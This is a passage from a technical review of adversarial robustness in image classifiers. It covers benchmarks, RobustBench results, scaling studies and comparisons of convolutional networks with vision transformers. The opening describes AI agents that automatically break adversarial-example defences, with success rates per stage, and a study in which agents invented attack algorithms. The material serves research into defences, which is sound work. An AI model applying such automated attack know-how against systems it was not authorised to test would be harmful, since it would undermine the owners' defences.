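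An AI agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must perturb the images within a standard limit. It succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy by more than half. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built an agent that works in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in the first version of the benchmark, and the table shows how many of the 51 research implementations it got through each stage.

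| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack it with an iterative method | 11 |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary software engineering. The agents failed at the first stage on twenty defences, and no model broke any of the 16 written in an early version of the TensorFlow library. Obfuscated gradients also stopped the agents. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the model never found the right fix. Giving the agent the paper that described the defence did not help, and sometimes made the results worse.

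Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the research implementations, so results on the exercises' tidy code poorly predicted results on real code. A break in this benchmark does not prove that a defence is weak, because the researchers may have run some defences with poor settings.

The scores rose within months. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations, and that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do in late 2026. In *Claudini* (2026), a study of language models, AI agents invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than thirty existing ones. The paper argues that defences should, at a minimum, withstand this kind of automated research.

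## 2018 to 2026: How robust ResNet, Inception-v3 and later classifiers have proved

As Xu and colleagues remark, ResNet and Inception-v3 are very vulnerable, at least when trained in the ordinary way. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network that classified 74.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. FGSM cut this to 3.5% and a stronger attack cut it to 0.2%, both at an L-infinity budget of about 8/255.

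The best adversarially trained networks are ResNets, and they now keep about 75% accuracy at that perturbation budget. A classifier's vulnerability therefore depends at least as much on its training as on its architecture.

### Why success rates do not form one ranking

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ordinarily trained ImageNet networks. Targeted FGSM succeeded on under 3% of images at every perturbation size they tried, while iterative FGSM reached nearly 100%, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the kind of target.

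The attack's settings can also give a misleading picture of robustness. With $\kappa = 40$, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeds only if the wrong class's logit exceeds every other by at least 40, which means a very confident mistake. It almost never succeeded at this setting against MobileNet-0.50-160, a tiny network designed for phones, even though the size of the perturbations needed to fool that network made it one of the most vulnerable of the 18. The difficulty of reaching a margin of 40 depends on the range of a network's logits as well as its robustness.

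The same L-infinity budget can also appear as different numbers in different papers, because some scale pixels from 0 to 1 and others from −1 to 1. The last two columns of the table give the largest L2 norm a perturbation can have within each budget, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

| Budget | Pixels from 0 to 1 | Pixels from −1 to 1 | Longest L2, CIFAR-10 | Longest L2, ImageNet at 224 by 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
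| 4/255 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.87 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 3.48 | 24.3 |

A budget of 0.063 can mean 16/255 in one paper and 8/255 in another. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, 0.5, is less than a third of the largest L2 norm that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows, so networks' higher scores under it are unsurprising.

An attack's success rate also depends on which images are counted. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists an adversarially trained Swin-L, a large vision transformer, that classifies 79.7% of unaltered images correctly and 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The network therefore misclassifies 37.7% of all images under attack. Su and colleagues counted only images that a network classified correctly before the attack, and by that rule the success rate would be 21.8%.

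The 62.3% comes from 1,000 random ImageNet images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 59.6% on 5,000 images for what appears to be the same network. With 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so small differences between papers may be due to chance.

### Eighteen ImageNet networks under one protocol

Su and colleagues avoided most of these problems by testing all 18 networks the same way. For each correctly classified image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that produced a randomly chosen label. The networks' accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 56.9% for AlexNet to 82.7% for NASNet, which was designed by a search algorithm. Inception-v3 and three ResNets were also included.

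More accurate networks tended to give way to smaller perturbations. With $a$ for accuracy, the researchers fitted the average L-infinity distance found by iterative FGSM as

$$d = 0.029 \ln(1 - a) + 0.062$$

The formula gives a distance of 0.038 for AlexNet, 0.018 for ResNet-152 and 0.011 for NASNet, or about ten, five and three brightness steps out of 255. Halving a network's error rate lowers the distance by 0.02. The trend was similar for Carlini and Wagner's attack, and it held on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly.

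Su and colleagues' term "scaling law" is too strong for this relationship, because they fitted it to only six networks, chosen for having the best robustness for their accuracy. Low accuracy does not by itself make a network robust. AlexNet was the most robust of the 18 networks, while MobileNet-0.50-160, with a similar accuracy of 59.1%, was among the least robust. The formula also gives a distance of zero at an accuracy of 88.2%, but ordinary networks have since passed 90%. It describes a group of networks from 2012 to 2017 and gives little information about later ones.

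A network's family affected its robustness more than its size did. Different versions of ResNet were similarly robust, as were different versions of Inception or VGG. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper versions withstood slightly larger L-infinity perturbations. But these differences were a few brightness steps, and an iterative attack nearly always fooled the networks.

### RobustBench in 2026

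RobustBench provides the most comparable figures for defended networks because it fixes the perturbation budget and runs AutoAttack on every model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the RobustBench entries in July 2026, when the newest dated from 2024. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Images | Budget | Models | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Best model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
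| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 53.4 | 75.3 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 76.4 | 87.3 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 32.1 | 44.8 | 75.1 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 46.7 | 62.1 | 78.8 |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the features of an adversarially trained network. The three CIFAR leaders are wide ResNets, and the ImageNet leader is a Swin-L. ResNets are less robust than the Swin-L on ImageNet. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 38.1% robust accuracy for a WideResNet-50-2, a ResNet-50 with wider layers. Reznik and colleagues list a ResNet-101 at 42.2%.

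Robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same architecture or, for about half of them, a related one. The average loss was 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, 17.5 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because all 30 of its comparisons used the same architecture. Bunzel's headline gaps reach 29.5 points, but they are measured against the best ordinary model of any kind, so they include differences in architecture and training data.

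### Scale, synthetic images and a possible ceiling

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack had left the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues with 44.0%. By 2023 the record was 71%, mostly because researchers had trained larger networks on tens of millions of synthetic images from generative models. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much each ingredient contributes. They trained wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss as

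$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became. $E$ and $B$ both fall as the synthetic images get closer to real ones.

The fit suggested that $N$ and $D$ should grow at about the same rate, and that the earlier record-holder was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million weights then reached 71.6% with the same training computation as that record-holder, which had 267 million weights and scored 70.7%. A larger network reached 73.7% with more computation and 500 million training images.

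Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Approaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. They extrapolated the 90% figure from networks that all scored below 75%, so it is a rough guide at best.

To see where such a ceiling might come from, the researchers had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 altered test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. The three people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on these images than on the original versions. If people would classify the other 7,371 images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

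The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 can evidently change what a 32 by 32 image shows, at least when the attacker uses the gradients of a robust network.

The numbers are less certain than that conclusion, because there were only three raters, all of them knew the project, and AutoAttack had optimized the perturbations to fool the network rather than people. The paper also removes the invalid images from the test, which raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. Removing them could only raise the score, because the raters saw only images the network had got wrong.

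Stalder and colleagues tried to reach the same level of robustness with less computation. Their defence adds random noise to the image and then applies a bilateral filter, which smooths the image but keeps its edges. Combined with adversarial training on 50 million synthetic images, it scored 74.3% under AutoAttack, just above the 73.7% previously reached with 500 million. But a version of AutoAttack that averages over the random noise lowered the figure to 73.0%. The researchers also suspect that the filter masks some of the gradient. The defence still helped against an attack they designed to get around this, so it may reduce the computation needed even if it doesn't set a new record.

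Wang and colleagues scaled up adversarial training on ImageNet the furthest. Their method, AdvXL, keeps the computation manageable by doing most of the training on images of about half the usual width and height, with a single attack step. A short second stage uses full-size images and three steps. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of three sizes of vision transformer under 20-step PGD at 4/255.

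| Network | Main training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 54.9 |
| ViT-H | adds ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 60.5 |
| ViT-H | adds DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 68.2 |

A larger network hardly helped without more images. Their largest network, with a billion weights, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, well above RobustBench's top score of 62.1%. It also classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly, more than the median ordinary model in Bunzel's collection. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.5% on ImageNet with synthetic images, a slight improvement if it used the same budget.

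### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

When vision transformers appeared, several papers suggested that they were more robust than convolutional networks. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), PGD lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-101 from 77.4% to 2.0%, but left a comparable transformer with 14.3%. Larger networks trained on more images were about equally vulnerable, with the transformer keeping 16.2% accuracy and the ResNet 14.4%.

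*RobustART* (2021) reported that light adversarial training, with a budget of only 0.5/255, made transformers more accurate on unaltered images but convolutional networks less accurate. The paper presents such training as particularly suited to transformers.

Transformers also scored well after full adversarial training, but researchers often compared them with older ResNets trained with older methods. The next table shows how much the training matters. The ten-epoch results come from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), which also proposes changes to the training method. All figures are percentages, and AutoAttack uses a perturbation limit of 4/255.

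| Network | Adversarial training | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 10 epochs | 62.3 | 28.8 |
| ViT-B | 10 epochs, changed method | 69.1 | 34.6 |
| ViT-B | 300 epochs | 74.7 | 49.7 |
| Swin-B | 10 epochs | 73.3 | 37.9 |
| Swin-B | 10 epochs, changed method | 74.4 | 38.6 |
| Swin-B | 300 epochs | 76.2 | 56.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 300 epochs | 76.0 | 55.8 |

Swin-B's score changed by 18 points depending on how it was trained. After 300 epochs each, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and the transformer Swin-B were 0.4 points apart, and both scored well above the plain ViT-B. The choice between attention and convolution therefore explains little of the difference in scores at this size. The ResNet-101 that scored 42.2% had a shorter training schedule than the transformers Reznik and colleagues list beside it, so its low score is weak evidence that ResNets are less robust.

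Details of a network's design can affect robustness more than the choice between a vision transformer (ViT) and a convolutional network. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that changing the stem, the part that first processes the image, had a significant effect. Replacing the usual stem, which cuts the image into patches in one step, with a few convolutional layers made both ViTs and ConvNeXts more robust.

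Transformers may still gain more from scale. When Wang and colleagues trained networks in two stages on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 54.2% to 52.5%. With 400 million more images and larger networks, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5%. However, the researchers had tuned their training settings on ViT-B, which may have favoured the transformer.

### Do small perturbations matter to real attackers?

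These figures all assume an attacker who may change every pixel slightly but do nothing else. Gilmer and colleagues objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers seldom face such a limit. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign and need not make the result resemble the original. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that attackers in practice usually rely on simpler methods.

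RobustBench defends norm-bounded tests on the grounds that this kind of robustness has proved useful elsewhere, such as in transfer learning and in making networks easier to interpret. A better defence is that the budget defines exactly which images count, so anyone can check a claim of robustness and refute it with one successful attack. An attacker with more freedom can also do everything the restricted attacker can, so a network that fails at 4/255 is insecure against anyone with access to its gradients, although passing does not prove that it is safe.

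Some evidence suggests that the benefits extend beyond the tested norm. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network only against L-infinity perturbations, but it kept 70.4% accuracy at an L2 budget of 2 and 46.7% at an L1 budget of 75. These tests still used only small changes to pixels and did not measure how the network handles a covered sign.

Bunzel argues that an organisation might accept a loss of two points of accuracy on ordinary images as insurance against attacks, but refuse a loss of ten. The ImageNet averages allow a rough calculation of when adversarial training is worthwhile. Suppose that an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, and that an adversarially trained one classifies 46.7% of them correctly but loses 8.5 points of accuracy on all other images. If every error is equally serious, adversarial training reduces total harm only when more than 15% of images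 come from an attacker. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1.8%. Much of the disagreement about practical relevance is about how often attacks happen and how much damage they do.

Reznik and colleagues questioned whether a network that resists small perturbations classifies images as people do. For each test image, they picked two robust ImageNet networks and two classes, such as lion and race car. They searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture that one network confidently put in the first class and the other in the second. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. Sixty people chose between the two classes for 1,008 such images.

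Each of the four networks matched a participant's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched it at least 85.0% of the time. The networks had to average 50%, because exactly one of the two networks can agree with a person on any image, but individual networks could have done better than others, and none did. Swin-L and ResNet-101 matched participants' choices about equally often, although Swin-L resisted AutoAttack on 62.3% of images and ResNet-101 on 42.2%.

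Seventeen other robust networks, which the researchers had not used to make the images, provide a fairer test. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the researchers had selected images on which robust networks disagree. Even so, an attacker who can choose the whole image, rather than just make a small change to it, could find many images that these networks get wrong and people get right.
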